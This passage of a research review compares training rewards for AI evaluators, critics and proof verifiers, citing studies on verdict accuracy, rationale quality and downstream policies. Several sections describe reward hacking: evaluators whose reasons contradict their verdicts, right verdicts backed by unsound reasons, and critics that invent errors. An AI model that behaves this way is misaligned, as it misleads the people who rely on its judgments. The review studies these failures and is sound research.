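The evidence on training with the rationale reward alone is limited. Wang and colleagues tried it and report in a short note that the evaluator's verdicts became inconsistent with its reasoning, which they call reward hacking. They give no figures, so the size of any loss in accuracy is unknown.

The scoring method makes this kind of failure likely. The experts' points mostly explain why the preferred answer is better, so an evaluator that recovers most of them but gives the wrong verdict has probably argued for one answer and chosen the other. Its training may not have required the verdict to follow from the argument, so it had not necessarily learned to argue well for the wrong answer.

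A rationale score can easily miss such a contradiction. Sun and colleagues reversed the verdicts in 2,000 judgments and left the reasons unchanged. Their grade for whether the evidence supports the claims dropped noticeably in only 1% of cases, and their grade for covering the important issues dropped in 7%. But the grade for whether the reasons establish the verdict dropped in 95.5%.

That last grade counts any criterion the rationale doesn't settle against the verdict. For general questions, the criteria are correctness (weight 0.30), following instructions (0.30), completeness (0.25) and clarity (0.15). Suppose a rationale shows that A is better on correctness and instructions but doesn't compare the answers on the other two. A verdict for A then has a worst-case margin of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which converts to a grade of (1 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60. A verdict for B with the same rationale has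 a margin of −0.60 − 0.40 = −1 and a grade of 0. A rationale reward that includes this check would penalize contradictions between rationale and verdict even without a separate verdict reward, but it could still reward a mistaken argument that supports a wrong verdict.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested a milder change, in which the evaluator was still rewarded for right verdicts but could also get the rationale bonus for wrong ones. Its accuracy averaged 62.8% across seven tests, compared with 61.6% for verdict-only training and 63.4% for the full method. The paper reports 64.8% for the full method and calls the drop substantial, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the drop is about 0.6 points. The changed version scored higher than the full method on two of the seven tests.

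Rewarding the reasons behind wrong verdicts did little harm as long as right verdicts received a higher reward. One likely reason is that wrong verdicts rarely came with critiques that matched the human ones, so the evaluator seldom received the bonus. The two versions were also similar early in training and diverged only later, when the unrestricted version's critiques stopped improving or got worse, so a longer run might have shown more harm.

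### Extra rewards that lowered accuracy

In one case in the same paper, adding a reward for reasons made an evaluator less accurate than rewarding verdicts alone on all the training data. Human critiques were available for only some of the data, and the researchers rewarded both verdicts and reasons on that part and verdicts alone on the rest. They attribute the lower accuracy to conflicting reward signals.

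They avoided the loss by training a second model to predict the rationale reward for examples without a human critique. Its predictions became less accurate as the evaluator's writing changed, so they kept retraining it alongside the evaluator. The resulting evaluator did about as well as one trained with human critiques throughout. The loss therefore seems to have come from applying the rationale reward unevenly, not from the reward itself.

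Rewarding a number given alongside the verdict can also lower accuracy. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained evaluators to write out their thinking, choose an answer and rate from 1 to 3 how much better it was. The reward depended on the verdict, the format and the rating. With no weight on the rating, a 7-billion-parameter evaluator was right on 85.3% of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Its accuracy fell to 84.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 78.3% with 0.5. A 32-billion-parameter evaluator improved from 89.5% to 90.5% at the lower weight but fell to 74.8% at the higher one.

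An earlier version, *Think-J* (2025), also describes a reward based on the gap between the evaluator's scores for the two answers. The evaluator learned to push the scores to extremes such as 0 and 100, and changing the formula did not stop this. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 82.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 84.1% to 81.3% for Llama-3-8B. The Qwen result is safer to rely on, because the Llama scores are identical in every category to the paper's scores for the rating reward.

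These results show that an extra reward can lower an evaluator's accuracy by several points, and that the loss can grow with the reward's weight. Neither reward graded the reasons, though, so the results are only indirect evidence about rationales. As printed, both formulas would reward mistakes. The signs are presumably misprints, but if the code used the same signs, the rewards would have worked directly against accuracy.

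*Think-J* presents its evaluator as both accurate and interpretable. With training data from HelpSteer2, the evaluator was more accurate than a classifier that outputs only a score (85.3% vs. 77.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 84.1% vs. 83.9% with Llama-3-8B). But "interpretable" means only that the evaluator writes reasons. The comparison does not measure the quality of those reasons, so it cannot show whether better reasons came with better verdicts.

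### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

Training an evaluator only on verdicts can make its reasons worse while its verdicts improve. Wang and colleagues measured rationale consistency, the share of experts' points that an evaluator recovers. It was 0.2505 before training, 0.2108 after verdict-only training and 0.3718 after training with a combined reward for verdicts and reasons. During verdict-only training, the evaluator's rationale score declined steadily and ended about 24% below the score of the evaluator trained with the combined reward.

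The researchers also had a model label common flaws in the individual reasons. The largest change was in one-sided praise, where a reason praises one answer without comparing it with the other. This rose from 17.8% of reasons before training to 62.0% after verdict-only training, but fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that the verdict-only copy stopped doing more demanding checks because it could get about the same reward by using simpler cues. None of their seven flaw labels covers specific claims that are false, so the near-zero rates are not evidence that the remaining reasons were true.

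Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. The pattern did not hold for the smaller Qwen3-8B on this test, where verdict-only training left accuracy at 72.9% and slightly lowered spurious correctness, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

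The evaluators' vocabulary changed too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, critiques from the verdict-only copy contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Critiques from the copy with both rewards contained 4,436, and words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" were more common in them.

To check that the evaluators had not merely learned to score well with the grading model used in training, Wang and colleagues tested them with a different one. They also tested the evaluators on creative writing, with points from other annotators. There the main benefit of the combined reward was to prevent a decline in rationale consistency, which rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2526 but fell to 0.1677 with verdict-only training. The gain on HelpSteer3 was almost nine times as large, so much of it probably came from learning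 what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

Sun and colleagues provide a stronger check, because their training used no human reasons. Their evaluator still recovered more of the expert points, and its score rose from 0.2059 to 0.2624. They also changed an important fact in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs and tested whether the evaluator's reasons changed with it. For Llama, the share of rationales that responded to the edit rose from 64.5% to 88.9%, and the share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The reasons became more sensitive to the evidence, but Sun and colleagues do not claim that the reasons show how the evaluator reached its verdict.

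### Better reasons from verdict rewards

Training only on verdicts does not always make reasons worse. In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a speech evaluator that compares two Japanese recordings with an English original. It picks an overall winner, compares the recordings on five qualities (speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts), and cites audible evidence. The model first learned to imitate judgments written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded its verdicts but not its reasons. Verdicts on the individual qualities counted toward the reward only if the overall verdict was right.

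Overall accuracy rose from 69.5% to 71.8%. Human listeners then compared rationales from before and after reinforcement learning in cases where both versions had picked the same winner. They found the later rationale better grounded in the audio in 11 of 28 judgments, preferred the earlier rationale in 1, and saw no meaningful difference in 16. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur about 0.6% of the time.

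Several differences could explain why these reasons improved while those in Wang and colleagues' study got worse. The speech evaluator had just learned to write detailed rationales, and its reward covered up to six verdicts instead of one, so guessing was rewarded less. The listeners also judged whether the reasons fitted the audio rather than whether they matched a list of human reasons. The sample is also small, at 28 judgments, and excludes every case where the two versions disagreed about the winner.

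The speech evaluator's verdicts on the five qualities got worse at the same time. Their score, an average that weights ties and wins for each recording equally, fell from 52.4 to 47.6. Huo and colleagues explain that ties earned no reward, so the evaluator's handling of them could drift. After training that never rewarded explanations, the evaluator's explanations were better grounded and its overall verdict was more accurate, but its verdicts on the five qualities were less accurate. An auditor who saw only the explanations and the verdicts on the five qualities might wrongly blame the decline on a reward for explanations.

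In the same study, listeners often preferred the rationales of a version that had learned from a larger model. These rationales were longer, averaging 488 tokens against 322 for another version. The version that learned from the larger model was more accurate overall (73.8% against 71.7%) but scored lower on the five qualities (44.6 against 52.2). Listeners preferred its rationales mainly when at least one detailed verdict was wrong or when both versions had picked the wrong winner. Huo and colleagues suggest that length or persuasiveness may have swayed the listeners.

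### Policies trained by these evaluators

Another way to test an evaluator is to train a policy on its rewards and measure how good the policy becomes. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with rewards from RRM-32B and the other with rewards from Qwen3-14B, the two evaluators with nearly equal accuracy but different rates of spurious correctness. Both copies earned steadily more reward. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

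The unsound reasons may have been a sign that the evaluator relied on cues the policy could exploit, such as bullet points. But the two evaluators differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so this pair alone cannot show that the reasons caused the collapse. Comparing evaluators that differ only in their reward is more informative. The table gives the Qwen3-8B policy's average score on eight benchmarks after training with each evaluator. Before this training, the policy scored 53.9.

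| Evaluator's base model | No evaluator training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

In both cases, the evaluator rewarded for its reasons produced the better policy on average. With Qwen3-8B, verdict-only training made the evaluator slightly less useful than leaving it untrained, even though its accuracy was the same or higher on all three reward-model tests. Rewarding reasons did lower some individual scores. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the policy scored 26.9 with the 8B evaluator trained on both verdicts and reasons, 30.3 with the one trained only on verdicts, and 35.0 with the untrained one.

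Two other groups got similar results. Wang and colleagues tested policies on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts on which a model's answers are compared with a baseline's. The policy trained using an evaluator that had learned from both verdicts and reasons scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained using a verdict-only evaluator. On the remaining prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margins of error. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, four judge models directly compared policies trained using the same two kinds of evaluator. On average, the policy whose evaluator had learned from both won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%, and it wrote shorter answers.

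That paper also had evaluators choose the best of several programs on HumanEval+, a coding test. Without selection, the model writing the programs solved 77.1% of the problems. Using the verdict-only evaluator to choose among eight attempts lowered this slightly to 75.0%, while the evaluator trained on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 86.0%.

Lai and colleagues go further and argue that verdict accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful an evaluator will be. They define a fidelity score, the share of all cases in which the verdict is right and the reasons are sound. This score's correlation with the quality of the resulting policy was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy.

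Much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced a policy that collapsed. Across the six evaluators in the table above, which excludes RRM-32B, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on each test, but accuracy is also useful. With so few evaluators, adding one more could change either figure considerably.

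### Models with better reasons and less accurate verdicts

In some pairs of models, the one with better reasons has less accurate verdicts, which would worry an auditor. The table gives three examples from Lai and colleagues. GPT-5-thinking, unlike GPT-5-chat, reasons at length before answering.

| Test | Model | Verdict accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Fidelity score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
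| HelpSteer3 | GPT-5-chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| | GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| PPE-Preference | GPT-5-chat | 66.6 | 19.6 | 53.5 |
| | GPT-5-thinking | 64.7 | 6.9 | 58.8 |
| PPE-Preference | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.8 | 8.3 | 64.0 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 62.7 | 1.6 | 61.6 |

In each pair, the model with less spurious correctness agreed with fewer of the labels. The largest gap, 7.1 points, is between the two Gemini models. But as with o3 and o3-mini, the models in each pair differ in too many ways to show that a reward for explanations lowered accuracy.

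The labels may also be part of the problem. No model in the study agreed with more than 69.8% of the labels in PPE-Preference, which suggests that many labels are noisy or reflect personal taste. A careful evaluator could lose points for disagreeing with a doubtful label. Gemini-3-Pro wrote each reference rationale for this test after seeing the label, so the rationale supports the labeled answer even when the label is wrong.

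Spurious correctness, the measure of reasons, counts only cases with right verdicts. A model that gets fewer difficult cases right may therefore score better on it, because the remaining cases are easier to explain. This could account for some of Gemini-3-Pro's lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro, since Gemini-3-Pro has the lower fidelity score, which counts every case. Gemini-3-Pro was also both the grader and one of the models tested, which may account for more of the lead.

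The pattern also does not hold for every model that reasons at length. On HelpSteer3, turning on thinking improved both measures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising accuracy from 78.4% to 79.9% and lowering spurious correctness from 15.7% to 12.5%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.5% but also raised spurious correctness from 24.9% to 29.5%, the reverse of what happened with GPT-5.

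## Do critics trained to give useful feedback get worse at telling right from wrong?

Some critics get worse at telling right from wrong when developers reward them only for how good the revised answer is. Xi and colleagues compared critics trained this way with critics that had only learned to imitate examples. Revised answers improved in 18 of 22 comparisons, but verdicts became less accurate in 10. When the researchers also rewarded correct verdicts, both measures rose in all 11 settings.

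### Earning reward without a correct verdict

In most of these experiments, a critic comments on a model's answer to a mathematics question, and the model then revises the answer. The answering model's weights stay fixed, so only the critic learns from the result.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a loop with two probabilities. Let p be the share of original answers that are right, k the chance that a right answer stays right, and f the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Then

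accuracy of revised answers = p × k + (1 − p) × f

The critic's verdict does not appear in this formula and matters only through its effect on what the answering model does next. That model may ignore a false alarm or respond with a harmless change. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmless change from a system that writes web pages. The critic claimed that message selection on a page was broken because a hidden checkbox was out of date. Selection already worked, since other code controlled it. The model updated the checkbox anyway, and the feature still passed its tests. A reward based on the revised page would not have penalized this false alarm.

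Rewarding a critic for the results of its feedback makes more sense when the critic already knows whether the attempt succeeded. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to advise an agent after failed attempts at tasks such as online shopping. The adviser saw the score for each attempt, so it only had to explain the failure and propose a new plan. Its reward was the change in score from that attempt to the next. Xi and colleagues' critic isn't given a score and must decide for itself whether an answer needs fixing.

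### Overcautious and overaggressive critics

Xi and colleagues first tried three rewards that depend only on the original and revised answers. The table gives the reward for each possible outcome.

| Original answer → revised answer | Revised-answer reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
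| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critics were based on Qwen2.5-3B and trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The revised-answer and change rewards produced overcautious critics, which encouraged the answering model to keep its answer. Fewer right answers became wrong, but the share of wrong answers that became right hardly improved. The correction reward produced an overaggressive critic, which led the model to fix more wrong answers but did not effectively reduce the number of right answers that became wrong.

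The formula above suggests why. The answering model got about 66% of GSM8K's test questions right. At that rate, spoiling one percentage point fewer of the right answers adds 0.66 points to the average revised-answer reward, while fixing one percentage point more of the wrong answers adds only 0.34. Approving an answer is also easier than finding an error in it. The correction reward reverses the priorities because protecting right answers then adds only 0.2 × 0.66, or 0.13 points. The change reward behaves like the revised-answer reward because the only difference is that it subtracts the original answer's score, which the critic cannot affect.

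With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other, as would happen if its threshold for calling an answer wrong had shifted. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewards depend on how helpful the feedback is and not on whether the verdict is correct.

### Better revisions, less accurate verdicts

Xi and colleagues then compared several trained critics on three mathematics tests. All started from a critic that had learned by imitation. Two of the comparison methods use indirect rewards and are named after earlier systems, Retroformer (Yao and colleagues) and CTRL (Xie and colleagues). The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, in percent.

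| Critic training | MATH verdict | MATH revised answer | GSM8K verdict | GSM8K revised answer | AQuA verdict | AQuA revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.51 | 44.24 | 76.34 | 69.14 | 61.97 | 46.46 |
| Retroformer | 65.11 | 44.54 | 77.59 | 70.51 | 58.44 | 51.18 |
| CTRL | 69.29 | 46.14 | 76.71 | 70.58 | 62.20 | 53.54 |
| Full two-stage method | 82.80 | 48.60 | 87.44 | 75.89 | 69.92 | 56.69 |

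Revised-answer accuracy and verdict accuracy diverge most on AQuA, where Retroformer training raised the first by 4.7 points and lowered the second by 3.5. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced the collection that AQuA comes from, which has 100,000 algebra problems with worked solutions. The test set is much smaller. The revised-answer scores all correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 254 questions, with 118 right after imitation and 130 after Retroformer training. Most of the verdict scores do not, perhaps because some critiques contained no readable verdict.

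On a test of that size, the fall in verdict accuracy is about nine questions. If the two critics' results were independent, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points. The margin is narrower because both critics judged the same questions, but the fall would exceed it only if they gave different verdicts on fewer than about 8% of the questions. The 12-question rise in revised-answer accuracy could also be due to chance. These margins do not cover chance variation between training runs, and Xi and colleagues report the best result for each method, without error bars.

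The loss is clearer for Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K, where Retroformer training lowered verdict accuracy from 68.11% to 63.85% while revised-answer accuracy rose from 50.80% to 52.08%. The scores are consistent with a test of 1,319 questions, which would put the margin of error for the verdict difference at about 3.6 points. The 4.3-point drop is therefore probably not explained by the choice of questions alone. However, with 22 comparisons, it would not be surprising to see one result this unusual by chance.

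Critics can also help without giving useful verdicts. In another test, a Retroformer critic based on Qwen2.5-7B commented on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. The questions came from TheoremQA, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. Without a critic, the answering model was right 21.63% of the time, so a critic that approved every answer would have had the same verdict accuracy. The Retroformer critic's verdict accuracy was 22.38%. Even so, the answering model's accuracy rose almost eight points, to 29.38%, after it revised its answers. It may have benefited simply from a second attempt.

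### Indirect rewards that improved verdicts

The CTRL critic was also rewarded based on revisions, but its verdicts improved more often than they got worse. Verdict accuracy rose by 0.2 to 4.0 points in all six comparisons where the two Qwen2.5 models judged answers from models of their own size. It fell in four of the other five comparisons, which used Llama or answers from other models.

The weaker verdicts of Xi and colleagues' Retroformer baseline may reflect a less reliable training algorithm as well as an incomplete reward. Retroformer uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. CTRL uses GRPO, which compares critiques of the same answer instead. When Xie and colleagues tried PPO on critics, the extra network's predictions were noisy and training was unstable.

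Xie and colleagues' own experiments used programming problems, where the revised code can be run on test cases. Their critic, based on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, first learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only when the revised code passed. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the pass rate after revision rose from 8.36% to 11.76%, and the share of programs that revision broke fell from 3.03% to 0.85%.

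The paper measures verdicts with the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a kind the critic finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The average score over passing and failing programs barely changed, from 68.55 to 69.10. The score for one kind of program fell by 2.4 points and the score for the other rose by 3.8. The paper lists the fall under passing programs, but the two scores can't both be correct if only about 8% of the programs pass, as they did before revision. The labels may be swapped, or this test may have used a different mix of programs. Either way, the critic became much more useful without its verdicts getting worse on average.

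### Rewarding the verdict as well

Xi and colleagues' full method trains the critic in two stages. In stage one, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if not. In stage two, it maximizes

revised-answer reward + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × drift

Drift measures how far the critic's probabilities for its critiques have moved from the stage-one critic's. The paper gives β₁, the reward for a right verdict, as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix. At 0.2, a wrong verdict followed by a right revision earns 1, compared with 0.2 for a right verdict followed by a wrong revision. Even at 0.9, the revised answer counts for more than the verdict, so the drift penalty adds some protection against verdicts getting worse.

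To test whether the verdict needs protecting, they ran stage two without the verdict reward and the drift penalty. The results for Qwen2.5-3B, in percent, are:

| Critic | MATH verdict | MATH revised answer | AQuA verdict | AQuA revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 78.7 | 45.9 | 68.2 | 54.7 |
| Stage two without verdict terms | 77.7 | 47.3 | 61.6 | 53.5 |
| Full stage two | 82.8 | 48.6 | 69.9 | 56.7 |

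Without the two terms, verdict accuracy fell by one point on MATH and 6.6 points on AQuA. Revised answers became more accurate on MATH, but three fewer were correct on AQuA, so only MATH shows better revisions alongside worse verdicts. The one-point verdict loss on MATH could be due to chance, even if the test had 5,000 questions, as the scores suggest. The verdict loss on AQuA, about 17 questions, would be outside the margin of error if the two critics gave different verdicts on fewer than about 29% of the questions.

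Comparing the two versions of stage two gives stronger evidence, because they differ only in the verdict terms (the verdict reward and the drift penalty). Without those terms, verdict accuracy was 5.1 points lower on MATH, well outside a margin of about 1.6, and 8.3 points lower on AQuA. Xi and colleagues removed both terms together, so their separate effects are unknown.

Verdicts and revisions mostly improved together. Stage one rewarded only verdicts, but revised-answer accuracy also rose, from 44.2% to 45.9% on MATH and from 46.5% to 54.7% on AQuA. On MATH, a second round of both stages raised verdict accuracy to 86.5% and revised-answer accuracy to 51.0%. In a separate test, Xi and colleagues told the system which original answers were wrong, so only the quality of the advice mattered. The critic from the full method still produced the best revisions, which suggests learning to judge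 answers also improved its advice.

### Staged rewards for a web-page critic

Meng and colleagues tested a similar schedule on web pages. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, drafts a page, criticizes it and revises it. As critic, it sees only the requirements and the page's code, and judges whether the page meets each explicit requirement. A browser then runs tests that show which verdicts were correct. The verdict reward is

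share of unmet requirements caught + share of met requirements accepted − 1

A critic that approves everything gets a reward of zero when the page meets some requirements and fails others. The helpfulness reward is the average score of three revisions minus the draft's score. The researchers compared four ways of using these rewards and scored the resulting pages on the WebRise and WebGen-Bench benchmarks.

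| Critic's reward | WebRise draft | WebRise revised | WebGen-Bench draft | WebGen-Bench revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Verdict first, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Rewarding the critic for its verdicts first and adding a helpfulness reward after 15 updates produced the best pages. But the scores measure page quality, so they cannot show whether the helpfulness reward made verdicts worse. The critic and the draft writer share weights, so changing the critic's reward also changed the drafts. Revision added the most points with the helpfulness-only reward (3.7 and 11.9, compared with 2.4 and 4.7 for the staged reward), perhaps because its weaker drafts left more to fix. The staged reward still produced better final pages than helpfulness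 alone because its drafts were better.

Meng and colleagues also describe two critiques of the same petition page that gave identical verdicts. Both correctly reported that signing was broken, but only one found the cause: the code treated opening a petition as signing it. Only the revision based on that critique fixed the page. A verdict reward would be the same for both critiques, while a helpfulness reward would be higher for the one that led to the fix.

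### How easily the answering model gives way

The effect of a critique can depend on how readily the answering model changes its answer. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon right answers to science questions after criticism. The criticism came from templates that opposed, questioned or supported the answer without adding information. After this criticism, the large model Qwen3-max changed right answers to wrong ones on 7.0% of biology questions and corrected wrong answers on 4.7%.

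Xu and colleagues found that rewarding the answering model for its final answer can increase both helpful and harmful changes. With Qwen3.5-9B, that reward raised corrections from 2.78% to 3.89% of questions and right-to-wrong changes from 2.68% to 3.72%. A reward that treated the four possible outcomes differently raised corrections to 7.54%, with right-to-wrong changes at 3.33%. The critic itself was not trained, so these results do not show whether training makes critics more misleading.

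If a critic is trained with an answering model that rarely revises its answers, training may therefore not penalize false alarms that would lead a model that revises more readily to change correct answers to wrong ones. Testing the critic with several answering models or scoring its verdicts directly would reveal this.

### Finding more flaws and inventing more

Researchers had measured judging and critiquing separately before they began rewarding critics for revisions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to answer questions, judge whether an answer has flaws, and describe a flaw. To compare judging with critiquing, they had a model produce two answers, then chose between them using either the model's judgment of which was less likely to be flawed or its critiques, after people or a program had checked whether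 the flaws were real.

On summaries and logic puzzles, using a model's judgments to choose answers gave better results than using its critiques, while critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model may detect a poor summary from its author's writing style without identifying what is wrong with it. The gap shows that a model can judge an answer better than it can explain the fault, but it is not evidence about the effects of a reward, because these models learned only by imitation.

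OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, which comments on problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code and rate critiques of it. They trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then used its scores to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT does not give an overall verdict, so the closest equivalent is how many real bugs it finds and how many it invents. Inventing errors is also a problem in grading proofs.

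Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also to include false or trivial complaints. On bugs that contractors had found while rating ChatGPT's answers, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also miss more real problems, so reinforcement learning had not simply pushed the critic to complain more. McAleese and colleagues attribute these differences partly to CriticGPT's more conservative critiques and partly to its having had less training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had similar training, CriticGPT found more bugs and made fewer false claims.

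They could also adjust the balance without retraining the critic. For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + w × number of passages criticized

Raising w favored longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also reported more that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of w would be best for training other models, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

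## What do graders of mathematical proofs show about rewarding process as well as outcome?

Two research groups have rewarded proof verifiers for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, and the extra reward did not make either verifier's verdicts less accurate. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier whose reasons earned higher grades while its scores stayed equally accurate. A verifier from Shanghai AI Laboratory rejected more flawed proofs when trained with the extra reward, though the test had only 94 proofs. Both groups built on earlier experiments with models that solve problems.

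### Supervising a solver's steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school math problems in GSM8K. One version learned to imitate complete human solutions. Another trained on its own solutions that ended in the right answer. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step.

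The two versions got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% with imitation and 23.5% with answer-only feedback. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4% had a wrong step with imitation and 19.8% with answer-only feedback. One solution correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The human raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, and counting only errors that both raters marked, the rates were 4.8% with imitation and 7.9% with answer-only feedback.

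In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison for graders. People labeled 800,000 solution steps as positive, negative or neutral, and one reward model was trained to predict those labels. Another was trained only to predict whether each solution's final answer was right. For each of 500 problems from MATH, a harder problem set, each model then picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

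Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labelers. Step labels gave better results at every data size. OpenAI wrote in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that it did not know how far the finding would extend beyond mathematics.

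Neither study rewarded a grader for explaining its verdicts. Lightman and colleagues' model gives each step a probability of being correct and writes no reasons. Each step label is a verdict on part of the solution, so the result shows that more detailed verdict labels can improve the overall verdict. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier that writes out its reasoning before labeling each step and judging the whole proof. Its training labels draw on Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, but they too apply to the proof's steps and not to the verifier's reasons.

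A solver reaches its answer through its steps, so a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final-answer labels matched human step labels more often (85%) than it matched the final-answer labels themselves (77%). They warn that this may be specific to mathematics. A grader's reasons, however, describe someone else's work, so a grader can easily invent an error and still give the correct score.

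### How DeepSeek rewarded real errors

Shao and colleagues first trained their verifier on scores alone. Experts had scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned

score reward = 1 − |its score − the experts' score|

A matching score earned full reward even if the grader had invented the errors it reported. *ProofVerifier* (2026) gives an example of a correct verdict reached with little reasoning. A model repeatedly wondered whether to write "True" or "### True", complained that the proof was messy, and listed vague faults such as "computational mistakes". It correctly judged the proof wrong, so a verdict-only reward would have counted the response as a success.

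To grade the verifier's reasons, Shao and colleagues had experts score its written analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks each reported error against the proof and gives 0 if every reported error is invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all the reported errors are real, or there are none, it gives 1 unless the analysis is badly expressed or the score it gives the proof doesn't match its findings.

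The researchers then trained the verifier on the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. The table shows the result for a proof with a fatal flaw and one with a minor gap, assuming the analysis is correctly formatted and well expressed.

| Verifier's analysis | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward, fatal flaw (experts give 0) | Reward, minor gap (experts give 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right score, all reported errors real | 1 | 1 | 1 |
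| Right score, some errors invented | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right score, all errors invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of 1, no errors reported | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row reflects a rule in the meta-verifier's instructions that an analysis reporting no errors counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. A verifier rewarded only for the meta-verifier's grade could therefore earn full marks by approving every proof. Multiplying that grade by the score reward prevents this for fatally flawed proofs. But approving a proof with a minor gap still earns as much as scoring it correctly with partly invented reasons.

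After this training, the average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and Shao and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that its scores were as accurate as before. So the grades for a verifier's analyses can rise without its scores becoming less accurate. However, the meta-verifier that graded the analyses also supplied the reward, so the verifier may have learned some of the meta-verifier's preferences. The grade also ignores errors that the verifier misses. The rise therefore means that the meta-verifier judged a larger share of the reported errors to be real, but it doesn't show that the verifier found more errors. Shao and colleagues also trained the improved verifier to do the meta-verifier's task, so the reward was not the only change.

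Both models were then used to label new proofs. The verifier analyzes each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks any errors it reports. The proof gets the lowest score from these analyses if enough of the analyses that gave that score pass the check. If no analysis finds a real error, the proof gets a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure entirely replaced human labeling. The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert markers. This is good evidence that the verifier was useful, but it doesn't show how much the reward for reasons contributed, because there was no comparison with a version trained on scores alone.

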